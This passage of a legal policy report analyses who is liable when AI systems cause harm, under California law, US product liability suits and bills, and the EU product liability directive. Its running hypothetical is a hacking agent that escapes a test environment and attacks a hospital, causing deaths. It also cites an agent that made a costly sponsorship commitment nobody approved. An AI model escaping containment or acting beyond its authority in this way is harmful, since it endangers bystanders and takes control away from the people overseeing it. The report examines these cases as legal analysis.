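In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added with effect from 1 January 2026.

Few defendants seem to have used this defence. The California Legislature's analysis *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) described the bill as "largely preemptive" because nobody had tested the defence in court, but the law firm Baker Botts writes that some developers had tried it. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He found none, as the developers had all said that they took reasonable precautions.

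AB 316 leaves most of a negligence defence intact. A defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, and point to the fault of "any other person or entity". The hospital agent's developer could not argue that the agent alone was to blame, but it could argue that no careful company would have foreseen the attack, that the patients would have died anyway, or that the hospital should have had working backups. These arguments are hard to separate from the forbidden one. If an engineer testifies that the agent's behaviour surprised everyone, that is evidence about foreseeability, but jurors may take it as blaming the agent, and the judge would have to tell them which use is allowed.

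AB 316 does not expressly mention the claimant's own fault, but it preserves other defences, and California's basic negligence rule already takes account of people who carelessly bring an injury on themselves. The patients were not careless, so this matters more for someone like a user who turned off an agent's safety prompts and was then hurt by what it did.

The families could recover less money if the hospital was also at fault. Under section 1431.2 of the Civil Code, each defendant is responsible for non-economic losses, such as lost companionship, only in proportion to its share of the fault. Suppose a jury awards a family $600,000 for lost financial support and $400,000 for lost companionship, and assigns 80% of the fault to the developer and 20% to the hospital. The family can collect the whole $600,000 from the developer, but only $320,000 of the $400,000, and must seek the other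 $80,000 from the hospital.

AB 316 does not impose strict liability, which would make developers pay whenever their AI caused harm, although TechNet, an association of technology executives, opposed it on that ground. A Senate amendment of September 2025 spelled out the defences that remain. The families would still have to prove negligence. They would also have to persuade the court to apply California law. The court might not do so if the developer is in San Francisco and the hospital is in Phoenix, because the choice of law depends partly on where the harm occurred.

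### Tool, employee or independent contractor

AB 316 rules out blaming the agent but does not define the agent's legal status. There are three familiar analogies. If the agent is a tool, its makers and users are liable for their own carelessness, as they would be with a crane. If it is like an employee, its employer is liable for wrongs it commits within the scope of its job, even if the employer was careful ("vicarious liability"). If it is like an independent contractor, the person who hired it is generally not liable for how it did the work.

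Yao compares an agent to a tool, a contractor or an employee, depending on what the log shows the user asked for and the agent did. When a person controls each step, the agent is a tool. When a person sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent, it resembles a contractor. Yao's example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao would usually hold the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without asking responsible for its method, rather than the user. When the agent takes up a new goal that nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the employer's business for one's own. Yao would then hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, and the user would not be liable.

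This scheme works less well for the hospital. It mainly moves liability from users to developers, and here the developer was its own user. If the agent broke into the hospital to get something it needed for the test, it was using a bad method to reach the developer's goal. If it broke in for an unrelated purpose, it was on a frolic, and Yao would apply product liability, which may not cover a model that nobody has sold. If it doesn't, the families would have to prove negligence. Telling the two cases apart also requires a reliable log, and an agent running on strangers' computers may leave none that the developer controls. Yao suggests requiring developers to keep tamper-evident logs and allowing courts to draw conclusions against those that fail to.

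Treating the agent as an employee sounds better for the families, because they would not need to show that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan has several objections. An employer is not liable for conduct that serves none of its purposes, so an agent that went far enough astray might free its developer from liability altogether. It is also unclear what it means for a model to be negligent. One could compare its error rate with that of human professionals, but that becomes circular once the professionals all use the same model, and there is no obvious human equivalent of a general assistant that runs a house and burns it down. (A deliberate wrong such as a break-in is easier, he thinks, because a model can pursue ends even if it is not conscious.)

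His more basic objection is that vicarious liability directs attention to the wrong party. Suppose a user tells one of a company's chatbots that he is suicidal, and a week later a different chatbot from the same company, which has no record of this, gives him dangerous information. The second chatbot acted reasonably given the information it had, but the company may still have been careless, because it could have passed the warning on. For the hospital, too, the useful question is whether the developer acted reasonably in running the test as it did. Negligence is better suited to that question, although it requires the families to prove more.

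### Whether liability discourages developers from looking for risks

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the alternatives, but he concludes that liability of any kind could make developers less willing to investigate danger. Before the hacking test, for example, an engineer might propose studying whether the agent tends to break out. If the study finds that it does, the developer must pay to fix the problem or keep a document showing that it knew. After the deaths, that document would help the families prove foreseeability and causation, and might support punitive damages. A purely self-interested company might therefore decide not to run the study, or not to tell anyone what it found.

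Makers of chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to run tests or disclose hazards. AI developers face much weaker oversight, and most of the expertise about frontier models is inside the companies, so the public relies on those companies to discover what could go wrong. Ramakrishnan therefore calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" as well as inadequate, since it may obstruct the discoveries that better rules would depend on.

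Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve this, in his view. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger would still raise punitive damages and, in practice, what juries award for suffering. Evidence about causation would hurt the developer even more than it does under negligence, because causation would be most of what a claimant still had to prove. He describes a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights or offer the model only through its own servers. The servers keep logs, which could later show that a criminal used this model in an attack. Publishing the weights is riskier for everyone else but leaves less evidence. Under negligence, a jury can at least hold the riskier choice against the developer.

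The best reply is that failing to investigate can itself be negligent. Courts ask what a defendant should have known as well as what it knew, and *Lance v. Wyeth* expressly covers both. In an example from the California analysis of AB 316, a company sells navigation software without testing it around construction zones, and a car then accelerates at a road closure and hits a pedestrian. The company's breach is its failure to test. Plaintiffs make similar claims in real lawsuits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, over the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. A company that expects this argument has a good reason to test, and Ramakrishnan himself accepts that a developer can use its diligence as proof of care.

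This reply is strong for dangers that the industry already knows about. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer that never asked whether its hacking agent could escape would look careless, and its ignorance would not excuse it. The reply is much weaker for dangers that nobody has identified yet. To prove that the developer should have known of one, the families would have to show that a test nobody ran, and perhaps nobody had invented, would have revealed it. A developer that should have known of a danger pays compensation, while one that did know may owe punitive damages as well.

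So the argument holds for new risks, which worry Ramakrishnan most, but the strength of the effect is uncertain. He supports the argument with research on toxic chemicals and other dangerous products, but his own article contains some evidence that AI companies do not always behave this way. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point. OpenAI published both statements even though they could be very useful to a future claimant's lawyer.

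### Harm beyond what the developer can pay

Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns of this table are calculated from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected cost if always liable |
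|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society. But the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so the basic programme is the cheapest for it under strict liability. Under negligence, if a jury would treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which beats the $60 million expected cost of the basic one. It still would not pay for the comprehensive programme, because that costs $190 million more than the basic one and removes at most $50 million of expected liability. Ramakrishnan uses the example to show that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability, but the example also shows that those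 incentives may still be far too weak.

A developer that already expects to go bankrupt has little left to lose, so it might behave even worse. It may "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. This is not a concern in the basic hospital case, and perhaps not in the variant. At $5 million each, 120 deaths would cost $600 million, which the largest developers could pay.

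Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that injured someone if it had not investigated or disclosed the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. They could also make directors and officers personally liable after certain catastrophes if the company had not used independent experts. These measures would make ignorance more expensive, which is necessary for the "failure to investigate" reply to work for new risks. He doubts that they would be enough, and wants officials or independent experts to have the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now writes that they are emerging.

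## Product liability for AI models in the United States

In a negligence claim, the families have to prove that the developer was careless. In a product liability claim, they could instead try to show that the agent itself was defective, which may be easier than reconstructing what went on inside the company. But a court would first have to accept that an AI model is a product. Judges have only begun to consider this question, mostly in lawsuits over people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

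Product liability may not cover an agent that nobody has sold, so this section uses a commercial version of the hospital example, in which a security company bought access to the agent and the agent escaped from the company's test environment. The nine days and the deaths are the same. The developer is the seller, and the security company is the deployer.

### Defects in manufacture, warnings and design

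A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. The maker is liable even if it inspected every bottle. Such defects should be rare in AI models, because every copy of a model is the same unless something corrupts the file. Some developers publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave, and the families could argue that a model that breaks into a hospital has a manufacturing defect because it departed from that intention. A court would probably answer that the developer sold exactly the model it had trained, so any fault lay in the design.

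A product can also be defective because the seller did not adequately warn of a foreseeable danger. If the developer knew that its agent tended to look for ways out of test environments, it should have told the security company. The families would then have to show that the security company would have acted on the warning, for instance by disconnecting its machines from the internet.

A design defect affects every unit of a product, and courts use two tests to identify one. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited this test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Software that leaves a customer's computers and attacks a hospital is less safe than most people would expect, but the test may not apply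 to it because few jurors have any experience of hacking agents.

The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In many states, the claimant must also prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could have produced at an acceptable cost. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant has only had to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The test is based on the danger at the time of sale, so a product that could foreseeably kill 120 people needs better safeguards than one that could kill three, even if the actual accident kills only three.

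An alternative design for a model is hard to describe. An engineer can point to a stronger fuel tank for a car, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. Few experts could show that different training would have produced an agent that stayed contained and was still good at finding security holes. The families would do better to criticise the system around the model. A safer design might have limited which computers the agent could contact, or required a person's approval for each new connection.

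The patients never bought or used the agent, but this should not bar their claims. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court extended product liability to bystanders, partly because they have no chance to inspect a product before it injures them.

### Whether an online model is a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. An influential summary of the law, quoted in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, says that services "are not products" even when a business provides them. Product liability applies more easily to software inside a physical object such as a car, which is plainly a product. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a crash involving its driver-assistance software.

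A company that offers a model online can argue that it provides a service rather than a product, because customers send text to its computers and get text back, much as a client might consult a lawyer. But unlike a lawyer, who gives each client individual attention, the company offers the same model to millions of people. The usual reasons for product liability also apply: the company controls the design and can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers.

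Another objection to treating a model as a product is that it mainly produces words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. However, it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. By that reasoning, an agent that operates other computers seems more like a product than a chatbot's advice, which resembles the ideas in a book.

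Courts have recently paid more attention to what software does. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, traces this to lawsuits claiming that social media companies designed their platforms to be addictive. The companies argued that product liability could not apply because the platforms were services. Judges instead looked at individual features, and then took the same approach to chatbots. The European Union has settled the matter with a directive that expressly treats software as a product.

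### The chatbot death suits

The chatbot suits are the first to test whether someone can bring a product liability claim over a death linked to a language model. None of them involves loss of control in the sense used here, because the chatbots ran on their companies' own computers and the companies could have changed them or switched them off at any time.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company argued that software is not a product. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal trial court in Florida allowed the design defect claim to proceed. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes her reasoning that any harmful conversations with the characters "were only possible because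 of the alleged design defects" in the app. She therefore treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

This distinction can be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, and a character's remark about suicide is clearly an expression. But training a chatbot to agree with whatever its users say is a design choice that affects users only through the chatbot's words.

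The ruling also carries limited weight. Other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge, and at that stage Judge Conway had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that the judge could not consider evidence of what Google, another defendant, had done to fix problems its employees raised in 2021. No appeals court reviewed the decision. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle a group of suits, including ones over the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

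The leading case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after he died at 16. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, and the complaint alleges that it later encouraged him to harm himself and even told him how. His parents are suing for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to the think tank AEI, OpenAI responds that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to contact crisis lines or people he trusted.

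In February 2026 a judge combined *Raine* with similar suits as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The case covers twelve suits in all, according to the National Law Review, and the claimants allege that OpenAI rushed out a flattering chatbot without testing its effect on mental health. As of December 2026 the court does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the claimants, announced three new suits in October.

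Two groups of cases are closer to the hospital example because the victim was not the user. One concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Both estates are suing OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause his estate's case while hers continued in state court. The other concerns the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a court to dismiss that suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

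Families in the commercial version of the hospital example who relied on *Garcia* would have two advantages over the chatbot claimants. They would be complaining about a break-in, so the exception for "ideas or expressions" would hardly matter. Also, no person made a decision between the agent's actions and the deaths, whereas AI companies in the chatbot cases can argue that a user's own choice caused a suicide or a murder. *Garcia* would help families much less in the original version, because the hospital agent's developer had released nothing, while Character.AI had released its app to the public.

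### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Under Chapter 11, a court supervises a company while it reorganises or sells itself. The company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

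When a company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it automatically halt. Anyone with an unsettled injury claim must submit it to the bankruptcy court and will usually be paid only after lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the case. A buyer can normally take the business free of old claims, so claimants generally cannot sue the buyer.

In December Character.ai announced that a bidder had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. If that were the only money, and creditors owed $50 million shared it in proportion to their claims, each would receive about 64 cents on the dollar. The true figure could be higher, because Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). It could also be lower,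 because the debts may be well above $50 million and legal fees are paid first.

The families who settled in January are probably better off. The parties did not publish the terms, so it is unclear whether everyone had been paid by October. Anyone paid by early July can generally keep the money, because a bankrupt company can usually reclaim only payments made in the 90 days before it filed. Google, which is not bankrupt, was also part of the settlements. The hospital families would likewise have reason to look for a second, solvent defendant, especially if the developer were a start-up.

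### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. It would let injured people, their legal representatives, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General sue in federal court. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give stronger protection.

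The bill's definition of "harm" covers death, physical injury, damage to other property, financial or reputational injury, emotional distress, and losses that follow from any of these, such as the loss of a spouse's companionship. A single death qualifies, whether or not anyone lost control of the system or could regain it. The hospital could claim its lost income from cancelled operations, which ordinary negligence law would probably not allow.

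A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

- it designed the system carelessly;
- it gave careless instructions or warnings;
- it broke an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product; or
- it sold or distributed the system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

The last of these is strict liability, under which the developer would have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care". Claimants who allege careless design must prove that there was a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not clearly require the same proof for the strict claim. Read literally, it could make it easier to win without alleging carelessness, though a court might well add the requirement.

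Some of the details are well suited to cases involving an escaped agent. The definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in a system, so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising behaviour was not part of the system's design. In a design case, a jury could also infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from other causes.

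The bill might not help the families in the original hospital example, even though it defines a developer to include a company that builds a system for its own use. The strict liability claim and the proof of an alternative design both depend on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and there was no such time if the laboratory never sold or distributed the agent. The families would probably have to sue for negligence under state law instead.

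A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by deliberately misusing it. In the commercial version, the security company used a hacking agent to test for security holes, as the developer intended, so it would normally escape liability under the bill. The court would have to dismiss the company from the case if the developer was present and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the security company could be liable for everything the developer would have owed. This would protect families from a bankruptcy like Character.AI's, but a customer that may have done nothing wrong would have to pay.

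The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the suit was filed afterward. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. If the patients died in 2027, their families learned why that year, and Congress passed the bill in 2029, the families could sue until 2031. The Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that new laws do not normally attach new consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly provides for it, as this bill does. However, liability is usually justified as a way to make developers take more care, and this justification is weaker for conduct that has already happened.

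In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a nearly 300-page draft proposal that includes similar liability rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) summarises the proposal.

### The model Frontier AI Product Liability Act

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, from July 2026, is a model bill that any state legislature could adopt. The institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has also drafted a strict liability bill. The product liability bill would treat a frontier model as a product, even if the developer delivers it as a service, and the developer as its manufacturer. As in California, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously.

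Its definition of a frontier model is unusual because it depends on what could happen after a loss of control. The model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning. It must also be able to cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to critical infrastructure "if the model were to operate without meaningful human control". An agent that can disable a hospital would qualify regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

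The developer, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable if the model was defective and their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration. Developers also could not use contracts to make their customers cover these costs, a practice the institute says is now routine.

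The bill would apply to out-of-state developers. If Arizona adopted it, for example, it would cover deaths in a Phoenix hospital even if the developer was in San Francisco. It would apply only to harm that occurred after it took effect, including harm from models released earlier, so it would be less retroactive than the AI LEAD Act.

Under Section 7, a court deciding whether a model is defective still applies the existing tests, but must also consider the developer's safety precautions, its testing before release, and whether people could control the model. Control depends partly on whether operators could intervene "in time relative to the speed and reversibility of model action". Recoverability is therefore part of the test for a defect, because the time that people can reasonably take to regain control depends on how quickly the model can do damage and whether anyone can undo it.

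Applied to variations on the hospital example, the timing factor would probably work like this:

| Time to regain control | What the agent did | Effect on the case for a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Nine days | Caused three deaths, the first on the fourth day | Much stronger |
| Nine days | Ran up charges that a bank later refunded | Slightly stronger |
| 20 minutes | Caused a death after ten minutes | Stronger |
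| 20 minutes | Locked records that staff restored from backups | Weaker |

The nine days are therefore not too long in themselves. They are too long because patients started dying on the fourth day.

The developer's lawyers would probably focus on the words "model action". They could argue that the agent's action was locking the hospital's records, which was reversible because technicians later unlocked them. The families would answer that the deaths were irreversible. The families' reading is better, because the same subsection refers to whether a person "could have prevented the harm", and the harm was the deaths.

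The developer might also argue that the security company had full control until the escape and lost it by isolating the agent poorly. That could make the security company liable too, but it would not necessarily clear the developer. Under the bill, a control counts for little if it is "impractical to exercise under realistic operational conditions". A stop button that works only while the agent is inside the test environment is of little use against a hacking agent, which is designed to get past barriers.

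This goes further than the negligence claim over the delay, which would require the families to show that the developer could have acted sooner. Under section 7, the lack of any quick way to stop the agent would count against the product even if the staff had worked without sleep from the first hour. But timing is only one of many factors, so nine days would not automatically prove a defect. Several other factors, such as whether the developer's testing was "reasonable", closely resemble negligence. The bill would also favour testing the controls outside a laboratory, which could itself make a hacking agent more likely to escape.

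It is unclear whether the bill would cover the original example, in which the developer was testing its own agent. The bill makes every frontier model a product and counts a company as a deployer if it uses a model itself. But it keeps the rest of state product liability law, including the usual requirement that someone has put the product on the market, so a legislature that wanted to cover internal testing would need to do so explicitly.

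### Objections from industry

AI companies object that chatbots are too changeable to be treated as manufactured objects. In a case over a man's suicide, Google argued that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, but a slot machine's results also vary, and its maker still designs the odds. Before releasing a model, developers test how often it gives dangerous answers, which would be pointless if models had no stable tendencies. The objection is stronger when a company keeps updating a model, because a claimant must then work out which version caused the harm and whether it was already defective when sold. The institute's bill deals with this better than the AI LEAD Act because it covers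 how the developer "maintained" the model as well as how the developer designed it.

According to the UIC Law Library article, opponents of the AI LEAD Act also argue that it would discourage innovation, that uncertain liability would deter start-ups, and that existing law such as Section 230 already offers some protection. Section 230 is a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. It would be a poor defence in the hospital case because the claim is about a break-in, not published content.

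The objection about start-ups is stronger. The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system so broadly that the term could cover a forecasting spreadsheet, and it makes no exception for small companies. The institute's bill covers only models that could do serious harm, but it has no general revenue minimum either. A small company that built such a model would face the same liability as Google, with far less money to pay it.

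Supporters reply that companies take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. The same principle applies to AI, but a claim would be harder to prove. Parents can show a jury the broken toy, while the hospital families would need the developer's logs and test results. The institute's bill would require developers to keep such records for at least six years, and would let a court draw conclusions against a developer that could not produce them.

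## The European Union's product liability and AI laws

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It also makes clear that software is a product, which American law has not yet done. It covers products that companies first sell or put to use from 9 December 2026, and all 27 member states must write it into national law. As first published, it covered only products sold after 9 December, while the old directive of 1985 covered only those sold before that day, so neither covered products sold on the day itself. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) corrected this.

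The EU also has the AI Act, which sets safety duties for companies but does not provide compensation. To see how the two laws work, suppose the hospital is in Lyon.

### What victims can claim

The directive applies to software however the seller supplies it, so a developer that offers its model only through its own servers cannot avoid liability by calling the model a service. Information, media files and e-books do not count as products, so a chatbot's bad advice may be harder to classify than an agent's break-in, as in American law. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

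Only people can claim under the directive, not companies. They can recover for death and for personal injury, which includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A patient who was diagnosed with an anxiety disorder after nine days in the disrupted ward might qualify, but one who was only frightened would not. National law determines how damages are calculated and whether relatives can claim for their own losses. The hospital would get nothing under the directive for its cancelled operations or corrupted records, because it excludes purely financial loss and data used for professional purposes.

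The new directive does not allow member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability. The 1985 directive let them limit liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, as long as the limit was at least 70 million European Currency Units. Germany set its cap at €85 million. If 120 people died and each family had a claim worth €1 million, each family would receive about €708,000 under the German cap, and less if more people had died. Under the new directive, each family would be entitled to the full €1 million.

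The developer would also have to pay in full even if the hospital's poor backups contributed to the deaths, because the directive does not allow a manufacturer to pay less when a third party was also at fault. The developer could then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. In California, a family may have to collect part of its damages from the hospital itself.

If the developer is outside the Union, the families can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative, a person or company in the Union that the developer has appointed to act for it. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one before they enter the European market. But a representative may have few assets, and the directive does not require anyone to carry insurance. Member states can choose whether to set up compensation schemes for victims of bankrupt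 companies.

### Learning, updates and control

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The argument that nobody had programmed the agent to attack a hospital would therefore do little to protect a developer from liability.

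The listed circumstances do not include how quickly people can regain control of a product, although the Future of Life Institute's model bill does include this. Since the list is not exhaustive, the families could still argue that the public is entitled to expect that someone can switch off a hacking agent in less than nine days.

The directive uses the word "control" in a different sense from this report. A product stays within the "manufacturer's control" for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates to it. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from software within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If a developer sold a safe agent in January and a March update made it prone to escape, the developer would be liable for the March version.

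A developer can therefore have legal control of an agent that nobody can stop. It may also lack legal control of a copy running on a stranger's computer, because it may be unable to update that copy. Lacking control would rarely help the developer in the hospital case, since the agent must have been able to escape before it did. The outcome would be less clear if the escaped copy had taught itself on the sixth day to destroy backups. The developer could argue that this defect arose outside its control, and the families would answer that the original defect was the agent's ability to learn such things.

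### Disclosure and presumptions

The families must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents and present technical material in a form that outsiders can understand. The judge can take steps to protect trade secrets.

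The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes.

If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court must also presume causation. In technically complex cases where the families would face "excessive difficulties" even after disclosure, they need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the deaths, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes their case hard to prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

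In the commercial version of the example, in which a security company bought access to the agent, the families would probably argue obvious malfunction first. The company was using the agent to look for security holes, as the developer intended, and the agent attacked a hospital that nobody had asked it to test. Ramakrishnan has proposed a similar rule for American negligence cases, but it is not yet law there. The developer's best answer might be that the security company had set the agent up wrongly and the agent was working as configured.

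The presumptions are less useful if a patient was already close to death, because the developer could use the medical evidence to rebut a presumption of causation.

### Undiscoverable risks and time limits

A developer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is called the development risk defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is no defence. If a developer never tested whether its agent could escape, the defence would fail if a known test would have revealed the danger. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered such a risk. The defence is more likely to succeed for a kind of failure that no existing test could detect.

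Member states may remove the defence within limits. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, so a developer could be liable for a death its agent causes in Helsinki but not for one the same agent causes in Berlin.

The families have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. They also lose the right to compensation ten years after the product first went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. If a developer released an agent in January 2027 and it killed a patient in December 2036, the family would have about a month to sue. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and according to the preamble, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. Because models change so often, the ten-year limit may seldom matter.

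### National laws

Many countries were slow to adopt the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey written less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting it. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven more, including France, had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

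The families in Lyon could be worse off if France is late in passing a law to implement the directive. A directive binds governments, so people normally cannot enforce it against a private company until their country has implemented it. French judges would have to interpret existing French law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they might not be able to create a new disclosure procedure by doing so.

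The states are supposed to adopt nearly identical rules, because the directive bars stricter laws as well as weaker ones. But Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier for claimants there to use. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### An agent that was never on the market

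In the original example, the developer was still testing the agent when it escaped. This may defeat the claim, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing on the market means supplying a product in the Union for the first time as part of a business. Putting into service means using a product in the Union for the first time as part of a business, when it has not yet been placed on the market. A company that makes a product for its own use can be a manufacturer, so the developer may count as one even if it never sells the agent.

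| Before the escape | Does the directive apply to the agent? |
|---|---|
| A security company in Germany bought access to it | Yes |
| The developer sold it only to American customers | Probably not |
| A laboratory in Paris used it to protect its own network | Probably |
| A laboratory in Paris was testing it before release | Unclear |
| A laboratory in San Francisco was testing it before release | Almost certainly not |

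In the last case, the agent reached the Union only by breaking into a hospital, which is hard to describe as its developer's first business use of the agent there.

The closest precedent for the laboratory in Paris is *Veedfald* (2001), which the EU's Court of Justice decided under the 1985 directive. A Danish hospital pharmacy had made a fluid for flushing donated kidneys, and the fluid ruined a kidney before a transplant. The authority that ran the hospital argued in its defence that it had never put the fluid into circulation, because it had both made and used the fluid itself. The court rejected that argument, which helps the families if the laboratory was already using the agent for its own work. But the court also said that the defence covers uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture is complete. An escape during a test before release looks much more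 like such a use.

The developer might also have been selling one copy of the model in Europe while testing another with its safeguards switched off. The directive does not settle whether the tested copy would then count as a product already on the market, as the families would argue, or as a different product, as the developer would argue.

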